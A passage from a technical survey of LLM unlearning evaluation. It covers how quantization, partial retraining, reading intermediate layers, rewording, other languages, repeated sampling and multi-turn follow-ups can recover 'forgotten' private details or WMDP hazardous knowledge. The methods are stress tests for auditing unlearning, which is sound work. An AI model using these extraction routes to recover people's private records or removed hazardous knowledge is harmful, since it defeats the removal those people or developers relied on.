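Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, illustrate this with a block of parameters whose largest value is 200. The rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a parameter from 30 to 36, both values round to 25 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 35.9, so most of the change remains. Rounding removes small changes, which are the kind unlearning methods usually make in order to protect the rest of the model.

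Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning on news articles and Harry Potter books. Across methods with a retain term, the unlearned models kept 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% when their weights were rounded to 4 bits, while rounding to 8 bits made little difference. After gradient ascent with a KL retain term, the score on questions about the forgotten articles rose from 27.1 at full precision to 50.9 at 4 bits, close to the original model's 54.4 at 4 bits. A reference model retrained without those articles rose only from 33.1 to 36.0, so rounding brought back knowledge that the unlearned model still held.

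*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models made to unlearn the same news articles kept about 13% of the original knowledge at full precision and 54% at 4 bits. Imitating the rounding during unlearning and updating only selected layers reduced the amount of knowledge that remained at 4 bits. For NPO with a KL retain term, the 4-bit score on forgotten articles fell from 53.7 to 29.3, but the score on articles the model should have kept also fell, from 48.8 to 31.6.

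The audit by Hu and colleagues found a different result for private details. Rounding the model to 4 bits left the error on insurance numbers at 0.87 after gradient ascent and 1.00 after the version with a KL retain term. Rounding also weakened the more successful test, which chooses the least likely digits. For the KL version, the error on that test rose from 0.11 at full precision to 0.80 at 4 bits. An auditor who tested only the 4-bit model would have missed most of what the full-precision model revealed.

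Hu and colleagues attribute the weak effect of rounding to the kind of information being unlearned, but their training set-up could also explain it. They unlearned with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, and used learning rates at least 20 times the highest common in unlearning benchmarks. Larger changes are more likely to survive rounding, regardless of what is being unlearned.

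Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested LoRA on the news articles and Harry Potter books. With LoRA, NPO and a KL retain term, the score for reproducing the books word for word rose only from 16.8 to 17.0 when the model was rounded to 4 bits. But in their runs rounding brought back no word-for-word recall even without LoRA, and the corresponding score fell from 51.4 to 38.7. The size of the effect evidently depends on details of training, so a fair comparison of private records with domain knowledge would have to use the same settings for both.

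### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a model has merely learned to withhold a group of facts, training it to state some of them again may bring back the rest. Deeb and Roger built a test on this. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The facts had to be independent, so that learning one would not help anyone guess another. They report the recovery rate:

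accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They tested RMU, gradient ascent with retain-set training, and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The result depended on the dataset.

The recovery rate was at least 88% with every method for facts the model had learned in pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events and answers from MMLU. Models also regained most of their hazardous knowledge. Correct guesses on these four-choice questions inflate the rate somewhat, but not enough to change the conclusion.

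The fourth dataset consisted of invented people with random birth years, which the researchers first had to train the model on. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%, which is about the rate expected for a model that had never seen the birth years. Such a model scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, which would be a recovery rate of a little over 30% if the original model gave nearly all the birth years correctly.

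Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easier to remove because the model learned them in a short period of extra training, while it learned the other facts in pretraining. The result may therefore not mean that private facts are easier to remove than general ones. If a model learned Bohm's number in pretraining, removing it may be more like removing the dates of historical events.

The birthday result was also sensitive to a small change in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the forgotten information. The researchers found the duplicates thanks to a reviewer's question, and replacing them reversed the finding for two of the three methods.

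Deeb and Roger checked whether the test could detect hidden birthdays. They trained the birthdays into only the first half of the model's layers and applied unlearning to only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the model. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test might still miss hidden facts if the model stored each fact in a separate place.

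Gradient ascent with retain-set training thus did well on random birthdays in this test, while Hu and colleagues recovered most of the digits of insurance numbers after the same method was applied. The models and experimental details differ, but the tests also rely on different traces of the information. One uses a shared tendency to withhold answers, and the other uses the position of the true answer among the alternatives, so a method that passes one test should still be checked with the other.

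Later results on real records are mixed. *Sleeping Secrets* notes that fine-tuning on genuine private records can bring back personal details that a model learned earlier. Further training raised the recovery of Enron email addresses from 42% to 63% in a model that had once seen them, while recovery stayed at 13% in a matched control model that had not. The gain almost disappeared after NPO and was much smaller when names and answers were paired at random. Email addresses follow patterns that a random phone number lacks, so Bohm's number may be harder to bring back this way.

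### Traces in the middle layers

A model can stop giving an answer even though the answer can still be read from its intermediate layers. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested for this in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They used ROME, which changes one layer to alter a single fact, to make the model give a meaningless reply instead of the true answer. They then used the model's final step to turn the activations of intermediate layers into token probabilities. The "deleted" answer often became likely in the middle layers and unlikely again before the final layer.

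Patil and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer was among a small number of candidates. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with 20 candidates and 18% with one. They justify the longer list on the grounds that someone can try 20 passwords or write to 20 possible email addresses, and that a person whose phone number is one of ten candidates has little privacy.

Making the intermediate layers uninformative as well reduced the attack's success rate from 38% to 2.4%, although reworded questions still recovered the answer 28% of the time. A narrower defence reduced the success rate of one method of reading the layers to 4.4%, but a second method still succeeded 20.3% of the time. Each result applies only to the attack tested, so the defences would have to be tested again against any new attack.

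The facts came from general-knowledge datasets, and each answer was a single token, such as "Spain". A list of 20 countries may well include the right one even if the model never knew it. But 20 guesses at a random seven-digit number would have a two in a million chance of including the right one, so recovering a phone number with the same attack would be much stronger evidence that the model still held it.

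### Which claims each test can support

An auditor learns more from recovering information than from failing to recover it. If the auditor obtains a random value that was not in the prompt or the retraining data, the model must have held it, but when an attempt fails, a different one might still succeed.

| Test | What recovery supports | What failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | The model still gives the information | It does not answer these questions correctly |
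| Most or least likely valid characters | The true value still stands out among the alternatives | It does not stand out at the end tested |
| Lower precision | Rounding undoes the unlearning | The compressed model passes the same questions |
| Retraining on some facts | The model still held the others, if the facts are independent | This retraining did not bring them back |
| Reading intermediate layers | Some layers still carry the answer | This way of reading them does not find it |

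When information can be guessed, recovering it supports these claims only if a reference model retrained without that information does clearly worse. For virology, this means comparing the models' scores over many questions, and even a good score is weak evidence about facts or skills the questions don't cover.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a rule for declaring success. Let V be the amount of the target still obtainable by route p, with access a, at time h after unlearning, and let ε be the most that is acceptable for that route. A model passes only if

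V(p, a, h) ≤ ε(p) for every p, a and h in the declared test plan

and only if it has also kept enough of its other abilities and changed little else. One failure rules out a pass, and a missing test leaves the claim unsupported. For Bohm's number, ε can be close to the chance of a lucky guess. For virology, someone has to decide how much remaining knowledge is tolerable.

Even if the model passes every test, the tests cover only the routes in the plan. To establish removal in the strict sense that Bogen and colleagues use, an auditor would need to examine the training corpus as well as the model and confirm that the choir page and all its copies were missing.

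## From completing text to answering questions

Early tests of unlearning in language models checked whether a model could still continue a passage it had memorised. To test for Teresa Bohm's number, a tester would type the beginning of the choir page and look for 555-0142 in the model's continuation. Chatbot users rarely have the page, and instead ask for Bohm's number in whatever wording or language they like. They expect a sensible reply even if the model has forgotten the answer.

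### Continuing a known passage

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used gradient ascent to make GPT-Neo, a family of open base models, forget 200-token passages from its training data. They measured the result in two ways. Memorisation accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable next token is the true one. For a passage of T tokens it is

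MA = (correct next-token predictions) / (T − 1)

The model sees the true text up to each position, so an early mistake does not affect later predictions.

Extraction likelihood is closer to a real attempt at extraction, because the model has to write on its own. The tester cuts the passage at one position after another, lets the model continue from each cut, and compares the continuation with the true remainder:

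EL_n = average over all cuts of (runs of n tokens in the continuation that also occur in the remainder) / (all runs of n tokens in the continuation)

Jang and colleagues set n to 10. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens after a cut, gets the first 20 right and then diverges from the text. The continuation contains 41 runs of ten tokens, and 11 of them match, so this cut contributes 11/41, or about 27%.

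They counted a passage as forgotten once both measures were no higher than their averages on 10,000 passages the model had never seen. For the largest model, these averages were 5.5% for extraction likelihood and 34.0% for memorisation accuracy. The model predicts about a third of the tokens correctly even in unfamiliar text, because much of any text is predictable. The table shows the results of forgetting 32 passages at once.

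| Parameters | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorisation accuracy (%) | Accuracy on nine classification tests (%) | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The middle row matters most for a chatbot. That model forgot the passages and kept its classification accuracy, but it lost a quarter of its dialogue score. A developer who tested only completion and classification would have missed that loss.

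Both measures suit long passages better than phone numbers. Seven digits are only 3.5% of a 200-token page, so a model could predict every digit of Bohm's number and still fall below the threshold for memorisation accuracy. If it can no longer predict the words around the number, no run of ten tokens will match either, because the number is only seven tokens long.

Jang and colleagues also judged each group of passages by its average. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) examined the individual passages behind such an average. They applied gradient ascent to 32 passages until the average memorisation accuracy met the threshold of about 33%. Five passages still scored above 60%, and eight had fallen below 10%, which pulled the average down.

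One proposed measure counts the passages whose scores end up outside a normal range, set at 15% to 60%. It includes very low scores because an unusually improbable text also stands out to someone who can inspect the model. In a test that unlearned 16 passages from the largest model, ordinary gradient ascent left an average of seven outside the range. A selective version, which at first updates only on passages still above a set limit, left an average of 0.8. A developer who wants to know how many passages a user could still extract should count the high scores separately, because the model doesn't recite a passage that scores 5%.

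### What chat training can hide

A chat model may have memorised a text even if it does not recite it in ordinary conversation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes stopped repeating the word and wrote out passages from its training data. Chat training had changed how the model usually responded but had not removed these passages.

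The opposite can also happen. In the LACUNA experiments, a little question-and-answer training brought out details that the base models could not reliably produce. A tester therefore has to try both completion and questions.

Unlearning can also suppress knowledge without removing it. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models about TOFU's invented authors, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make them answer "I don't know" to questions about a few of them. They compared the models' activations before and after unlearning and found that the early layers had hardly changed. Shifting the unlearned model's activations along a single direction to reverse the difference restored about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B, without further training. This is strong evidence that unlearning had suppressed the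 knowledge, although a chatbot user could not recover it this way without access to the activations.

### A competition in both formats

*LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests both text completion and question answering on the same documents. Its three parts are short invented stories, biographies of invented people, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Each invented person has a birthday, a phone number of ten random digits, a US social security number, an email address and a home address. The researchers trained two versions of OLMo, an open language model, to memorise all 1,387 documents. About half of the documents form the forget set and the rest form the retain set.

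In the completion test, the model continues each document from a random point in its second half, and the text-overlap score ROUGE-L measures how closely the continuation matches the original. In the question test, the model answers questions about details such as a person's date of birth, and only an exact match, ignoring capitalization, counts as correct. The two scores are not on the same scale, because only continuations can earn partial credit.

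The group then ran a public competition on the benchmark, which they describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025). Entrants submitted code, and the organisers ran it on private forget and retain sets. The final score was the mean of three parts:

- The task score is the harmonic mean of 12 results, one for each combination of document type, test format, and forget or retain set. A single result near zero pulls it close to zero.
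- The membership score is 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|. The AUC measures how well someone can tell, from the model's prediction loss, which biographies it trained on. An AUC of 0.5 means they can only guess, and gives the full score of 1.
- The third part is accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the organisers excluded entries that scored below 0.371, three quarters of the original accuracy.

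The next table shows some of the task results for the larger model. Higher is better in every column, so 1 in a forget column means complete forgetting.

| Team and documents | Forget, completion | Forget, questions | Retain, completion | Retain, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA, invented people | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| YNU, invented people | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
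| Mr. Snuffleupagus, invented people | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.290 | 0.167 |
| AILS-NTUA, real biographies | 0.979 | 0.951 | 0.556 | 0.844 |
| YNU, real biographies | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.749 | 0.970 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus, real biographies | 0.916 | 0.566 | 0.145 | 0.526 |

The last row shows why one format is not enough. After unlearning with representation misdirection (RMU), the model reproduced almost none of the biographies it was supposed to forget but still answered about 43% of the questions about them correctly. With invented people, the same method removed every targeted answer and most of the answers about everyone else.

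The two best teams in the table scored almost perfectly on the part about invented people. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest this part is easier because its answers are short facts. It also resembles Bohm's request more closely than most tests do, since the model had to forget some people's phone numbers and keep others'. However, as with TOFU's invented authors, the model had learned these numbers only during brief extra training.

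AILS-NTUA won with a final score of 0.706. The team combined gradient ascent on small batches of the forget set with ordinary training on a larger sample of the retain set. Its model's MMLU accuracy fell from 0.494 to 0.443, and the model responded to some prompts with meaningless tokens. ZJUKLAB came second, with a higher task score than AILS-NTUA (0.944 against 0.827) but a membership score of only 0.048, which corresponds to an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. An AUC of 0.976 would mean that the forgotten biographies were still recognizable as training data, while 0.024 would mean that unlearning had made them suspiciously improbable. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team's own paper, warns that membership and text-overlap scores are not enough to show that unlearning succeeded.

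Even a model that has lost everything it learned can get a high combined score. Srivasthav P and Garlapati (2025), in *Cyber for AI at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, replaced all the parameters of the larger model with random starting values. By their calculation, this model scored 0.397, although its task score was zero. It did well on membership because every text was equally unfamiliar to it, and it got about a quarter of the MMLU questions right by guessing. The fourth-placed team in the competition scored 0.376. The MMLU limit would have excluded the random model, but the organisers set no such limit for the 1-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.402 with random values.

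### What the model should reply

In a completion test, it hardly matters what a model writes in place of a forgotten number, but a chatbot user has to read the reply and may act on it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, therefore require a reply to be fluent and relevant as well as free of the forgotten information. Their example is a question about how fans can contact Priya Gupta, an invented person. One unlearned model repeats the word "at", and another gives her email address. Only the third, which suggests the usual electronic channels, meets all the requirements.

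The main options differ in what they tell a user who asks for Bohm's number.

| Reply | Leakage | Truthfulness | What it suggests about Bohm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | None in the text, though the number may leave a trace in the probabilities | Makes no claim | Someone has altered the model's response to her name, if other names get normal replies |
| "I can't share that" | None in the text | True if it describes a rule | The model may hold her number, or she may have asked for its removal |
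| "I don't know" | None in the text | True only if the number is really gone | Little, if the model replies in the same way about strangers |
| An invented number | None, unless it resembles the real one | False, and the number may belong to someone else | Little |
| A vague suggestion, such as asking the choir | Only what the suggestion contains | Depends on the suggestion | Any connection it mentions |

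An invented number is the worst reply for the public, but a model retrained without the sensitive data might also invent one. A developer who wants honest replies therefore has to do better than match a retrained model's behavior.

A refusal has a less obvious cost. *Learning to Refuse*, a paper from 2024, proposes training a model to decline questions about protected people while still answering questions about others. The more precisely a model does this, the more a refusal reveals. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has asked for removal and that the model refuses 95% of questions about these people. If it also refuses 5% of questions about everyone else, the probability that a refusal concerns someone who asked for removal is

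(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

If the model refuses only 0.1% of questions about other people, the probability rises to about 49%. This may be harmless for Bohm, but someone hiding from a violent former partner may not want to appear on what is effectively a list. The safest reply is the one the model would give about a person it had never encountered, usually a plain "I don't know".

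Developers can install such a reply with model editing, which changes one fact at a time. Qiu and colleagues point out that editing needs a predefined new answer, whereas unlearning can remove information without replacing it. If the developer chooses "I don't know" as the new answer, editing becomes a form of unlearning, but it only suppresses the old answer unless that answer has also disappeared from the parameters.

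ReLearn trains the model on replacement answers instead of making the old ones less likely. Another language model first rewrites each question in the forget set in four ways: with different wording, added context, noise, and a different logical form, such as asking for the parts of an email address. It then writes a relevant but vague answer to each question and checks the answers for new private information. The developer also splits these answers into beginnings and endings, so that the model learns to give them when completing text as well as when answering questions. The developer then trains the model on this material, general questions, and a retain set.

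Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested this on the privacy part of KnowUnDo, the benchmark of invented authors with private and public details. GPT-4o rated the fluency and relevance of replies to the forget questions on a scale of 1 to 5. In the table, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) include ordinary training on a retain set.

| Method | Forgotten | Retained | Fluency | Relevance |
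|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 4.74 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 4.10 |

Gradient ascent scores best in the first column only because its output is gibberish, which contains no private facts. ReLearn's replies were almost as good as the original model's, but 12% of them did not count as forgotten, which is too many for information such as phone numbers. The criterion is also lenient, since a reply counts as forgotten if it contains less than 30% of the key terms in the true answer. A reply that repeated one key term out of four would pass, even if that term was the phone number.

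### The same fact in another form

ReLearn's rewritten questions address a common weakness, which is that unlearning may fail when a question takes a different form. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made models forget facts about 200 famous people and then asked for the same facts in different forms, including one where the model had to spell out the answer character by character. The table shows how much unlearning reduced the probability of the correct answer in Llama 3, relative to its original value. The last column covers questions about facts the model should have kept, where a smaller drop is better.

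| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out | Plain question, retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on "I don't know" | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% | 33% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| ROCR | 71% | 60% | 25% | 29% | 3% |

Training the model to answer "I don't know" worked best on the kind of question used in training and hardly affected multiple-choice questions. It also nearly halved the probability of correct answers to plain questions about other facts. The model seems to have learned to refuse a type of question more than to forget particular people. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary text about each person, so they also affected filling in blanks, but they had less effect when the model could answer with a letter or with separate characters.

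The multiple-choice figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. Even if unlearning removed the information completely, the model would still assign the correct letter a fair probability, so the drop would be less than 100%. When the model has to spell out the answer, the probability can fall close to zero, but the drops there were also small.

For Bohm, a developer should therefore test more than one way of writing the number. A user might ask for the digits in words, one per line or in reverse order. An update that makes the token "555" improbable may not affect the word "five". A user who already has four candidate numbers might ask which one is Bohm's.

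ROCR, Ye and colleagues' method, acts on the person's name instead of the answer. It finds the activation that the name "Stephen King" produces in one layer and edits the parameters so that the model treats the name as, for example, "Donald Trump". The edit takes seconds and had the largest effect in every column of results for forgotten facts. If the substitute were another private person, the method would suit Bohm poorly, because the model might give out that person's number as hers. The edit also changes everything the model associates with the name, so it suits a request to forget a whole person better than a request to forget one number.

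### The same fact in another language

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used translations of the TOFU benchmark to test whether forgetting carries over between languages. They measured TOFU's forget quality, which is the p-value of a comparison with a retrained reference model. A model passes if the value is above 0.1. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English (0.257), Spanish (0.197), Italian (0.249) and Hindi written in Latin letters (0.174), but failed in Hindi written in its own script (0.040).

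Although the model failed in Hindi script, unlearning in English had still brought it much closer to the reference there, since its forget quality before unlearning was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷. Forget quality also doesn't show whether a Hindi speaker who asked a question would get the right answer. The failure was clearer in the other direction. After unlearning in Hindi script, the model passed in that script but scored only 0.002 in English and less than 0.0001 in Spanish and Italian.

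Unlearning in English also reduced the model's general ability more in Hindi than in English. On TOFU's measure, it fell from 0.62 to 0.60 in English but from 0.41 to 0.28 in Hindi script. A developer who tested only in English would have missed both the remaining trace and the damage in Hindi. Lizzo and Heck tested one unlearning method on fictional facts, so the size of these effects may differ for other methods and for real records.

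Xiang and colleagues also varied the language in which the model learned the facts. They scored its answers out of 100 for how well they agreed in meaning with the true ones. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned the facts in German scored 90 when they asked in German. Unlearning with German examples lowered this score to 4, but English examples lowered it only to 49. If the choir page is in German and the developer writes the forget set in English, the model may therefore still give Bohm's number to anyone who asks in German.

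Even before unlearning, facts the model had learned only in English scored 93 in English but between 10 and 15 in the other four languages, so switching languages gave users little help in retrieving them. The greater risk in this experiment was using a forget set in the wrong language. Real information about famous people, and most knowledge of virology, appears in many languages in the pretraining data, so a developer would have to test those targets in all of them.

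### Asking many times

Most of the tests so far record one reply to each question, often the one that results from always choosing the most probable token. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different replies. If a single reply contains Bohm's number with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independent replies contains it is

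1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of replies leak the number, a user who collects 1,000 replies will see it at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, generalise this to answers that can be partly right. They give each reply a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it contains, and define

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, Sₖ)

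This is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. If every reply either contains the whole number or none of it, the definition reduces to the formula above. To estimate it reliably, they draw n replies, where n is at least k, and average over all ways of choosing k of them. If c of the n replies leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one leak among 200 replies, for example, half of all possible selections of 100 replies include it, so leak@100 is 0.5.

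They applied this to TOFU with a small Llama 3.2 model and sampled 200 replies to each question. They then used a separate model to check whether each reply implied the true answer.

| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

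NPO scored 0.745, but the retrained reference scored 0.622, presumably through lucky guesses. The difference, about 0.12, is a better estimate of how much information NPO left behind. By contrast, 128 guesses at a random seven-digit number would succeed about once in 78,000 cases, so almost any leak would come from memory.

After an initial round of unlearning, RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples replies from the current model, adds the ones that leak to the forget set, and continues unlearning. It therefore also covers wordings that were missing from the original forget set. Its scores are far below those of the retrained reference, so the model avoids even answers that a model without the information would sometimes guess. This helps keep the information secret in conversation, but an auditor may be able to identify the answers from their unusually low probabilities.

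Leakage depends heavily on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens, and top-p limits the model to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With top-p at 0.2, TOFU leakage hardly rose with more replies, even at a high temperature, because the limit usually excluded the forgotten tokens. With top-p at 1, it rose steeply. An operator can therefore reduce leakage without changing the model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose their own settings.

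Repeated sampling is harder to interpret when the target is a field of knowledge. On a four-option test such as WMDP, ten independent random guesses would include the right letter at least once with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also asked for free-form answers to WMDP's biology questions and had a language model judge them. After unlearning with RMU, leakage rose with the number of replies at the most random sampling settings and stayed close to zero at the least random ones. After unlearning with NPO, the model leaked nothing, but only because it wrote gibberish.

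For a phone number, a tester needs many more than 200 replies. If the model leaks the number in 0.1% of replies, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of containing no leak. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 replies without a leak. A tester with access to the parameters can instead calculate the probability the model assigns to the number after a given question, but must repeat the calculation for each wording.

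The other replies determine how useful a rare leak is to an attacker. If the model says "I don't know" 999 times and gives a number once, that number stands out. If it instead invents a different number each of those 999 times, the attacker cannot tell which of the 1,000 numbers is Bohm's. But in 10,000 replies, the true number would appear about ten times, while evenly spread invented numbers would hardly ever appear more than twice. False answers can therefore hide a leak from a casual user, but an attacker who keeps asking can find the true number by counting how often each one appears.

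## What dialogue history and user-supplied facts change

A chatbot's prompt for each reply includes the whole conversation so far, so every turn changes it. Earlier turns can cause the model to output information that it left out at first. The user can also supply the forgotten information, and the model may then be expected to use it.

### Asking the model to think again

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether ordinary follow-ups bring back hazardous knowledge. They tested two open chat models, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B, on WMDP's four-option questions. They applied gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), with and without retain terms, and also tested published models already unlearned with representation misdirection (RMU).

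The model had to answer each question with a single letter. The researchers then followed up in one of three ways. In the first, they asked the model to reconsider, without saying whether it was right. In the second, if its answer was wrong, they told it so. In the third, they did the same and also barred it from choosing that letter again. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, in percent.

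| Model | First answer | Asked to reconsider | Told it was wrong | Told it was wrong, old answer barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 59.2 | 75.7 |
| Llama, NPO with KL retain term | 25.0 | 51.1 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 31.9 | 53.8 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 55.3 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 24.9 | 28.9 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
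| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 29.2 | 39.8 | 55.8 |

A request to reconsider contains no hint about the answer, so a model that knew no biology would still score about 25%. The rise from 25.0% to 41.5% for Llama with gradient ascent therefore needs no correction for chance. Telling the model that it was wrong rules out one option. A model that starts at 25% and guesses among the other three options on every question it missed would reach

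25% + 75% × 1/3 = 50%

The figure of 59.2% is therefore about 9 points above chance, not 34.

This comparison is too strict in one respect, because the model often repeated its wrong answer. It changed only 58.1% of its wrong answers (43.6% of all questions), yet its accuracy rose by 34.3 points. About 79% of the changed answers were therefore right, compared with a third if it had guessed. When the researchers barred the old answer, the model's accuracy was more than three quarters of the way from 50% to the original model's 83.1%.

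Asking the model to reconsider gives equally clear evidence of hidden knowledge. The model changed 17.8% of its answers and gained 16.5 points, so at least nine in ten changes corrected a wrong answer.

Asking the model to reconsider is also a more realistic test than objecting only to its wrong answers, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which replies are wrong. A user who objected to every reply would talk the model out of correct answers too. But the effect of asking varied. With gradient ascent, accuracy rose by only 4 points for Zephyr on biology and 3 points for Llama on cybersecurity.

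The low first scores may exaggerate how much the models had unlearned. After gradient ascent, Llama's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 57.4% to 24.8%. It had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and the follow-up may have partly restored that ability. Pan and Wang suggest that the request to reconsider triggers extra reasoning, but the model had to reply with one letter, so it could not reason in writing. Whatever the mechanism, the model must still have retained much of its biology knowledge.

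Follow-ups achieved little with the RMU-unlearned Llama, which had kept an MMLU score of 55.2%. Pan and Wang attribute this partly to rigidity, because the model changed only 17.6% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. Rigidity doesn't fully explain the result, because when the old answer was barred, the model was right 36.8% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Knowledge may still remain in such models, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of it by retraining.

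Pan and Wang also varied the learning rate. With more aggressive unlearning, the follow-ups recovered less, but the models also became less and less likely to change any answer. A chatbot that doesn't change its answers when corrected would frustrate users on every subject.

### Five turns before the question

Pan and Wang then placed a short conversation before each test question. In it, a simulated user asked the model five questions, confirmed each right answer and corrected each wrong one. These questions came from either WMDP or the sociology part of MMLU, and were either multiple-choice with four options or open-ended. The next table shows accuracy after the multiple-choice conversations.

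| Model | Biology, no history | Biology, after WMDP turns | Biology, after sociology turns | MMLU, no history | MMLU, after WMDP turns | MMLU, after sociology turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3 | 73.9 | 69.0 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.1 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 24.8 | 24.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama, NPO with KL retain term | 25.8 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 28.4 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
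| Llama, RMU | 27.2 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 55.2 | 23.0 | 60.9 |
| Zephyr, NPO with KL retain term | 25.0 | 35.0 | 26.1 | 23.6 | 28.3 | 26.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 55.4 |

Biology scores rose by at most about 10 points, much less than after direct follow-ups, and the original Llama also gained nearly 7 points. In Llama, sociology questions restored as much biology performance as biology questions did, and MMLU scores rose too. The earlier turns probably helped the model more with answering multiple-choice questions than with recalling the subject. Another comparison supports this explanation. When Pan and Wang replaced the conversation with five solved biology examples, Llama with NPO and a KL retain term reached 37.6% with four-option examples but only 26.4% with open-form ones. Zephyr fits this explanation less well, because biology turns helped it far more than sociology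 turns did.

With RMU, the problem was that turns about the unlearned topic damaged the rest of the conversation. After five such turns, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 55.2% to 23.0%, but after five turns about sociology it rose to about 61%. The lower score was exactly 22.95% whether the earlier turns were about biology or cybersecurity, and whether or not they included answer options. The scores would be identical if the model had answered every question with the same letter.

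This probably happens because earlier turns stay in the model's input. RMU scrambles the activations for text about the target, and the model draws on those activations when it processes later text. A student who asks such a chatbot about viruses and then about a history essay might get useless replies until they start a new chat. Testing each question in a fresh chat would not reveal this problem.

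These experiments used multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of a field. They don't show how often a follow-up would bring back a private record. A model would be far less likely to guess Bohm's number than a multiple-choice answer, so a tester could object to each reply a few times and check whether the number appears, with hardly any need to correct for lucky guesses.

### A private fact spread over several turns

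Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple to Forget*, tested unlearning of personal facts in conversation. Their method, D2F, is based on the observation that most of the content in a sensitive answer is harmless. If a model generates the answer "Bohm teaches piano, sings in the village choir and has the phone number 555-0142", only the phone number needs to be removed.

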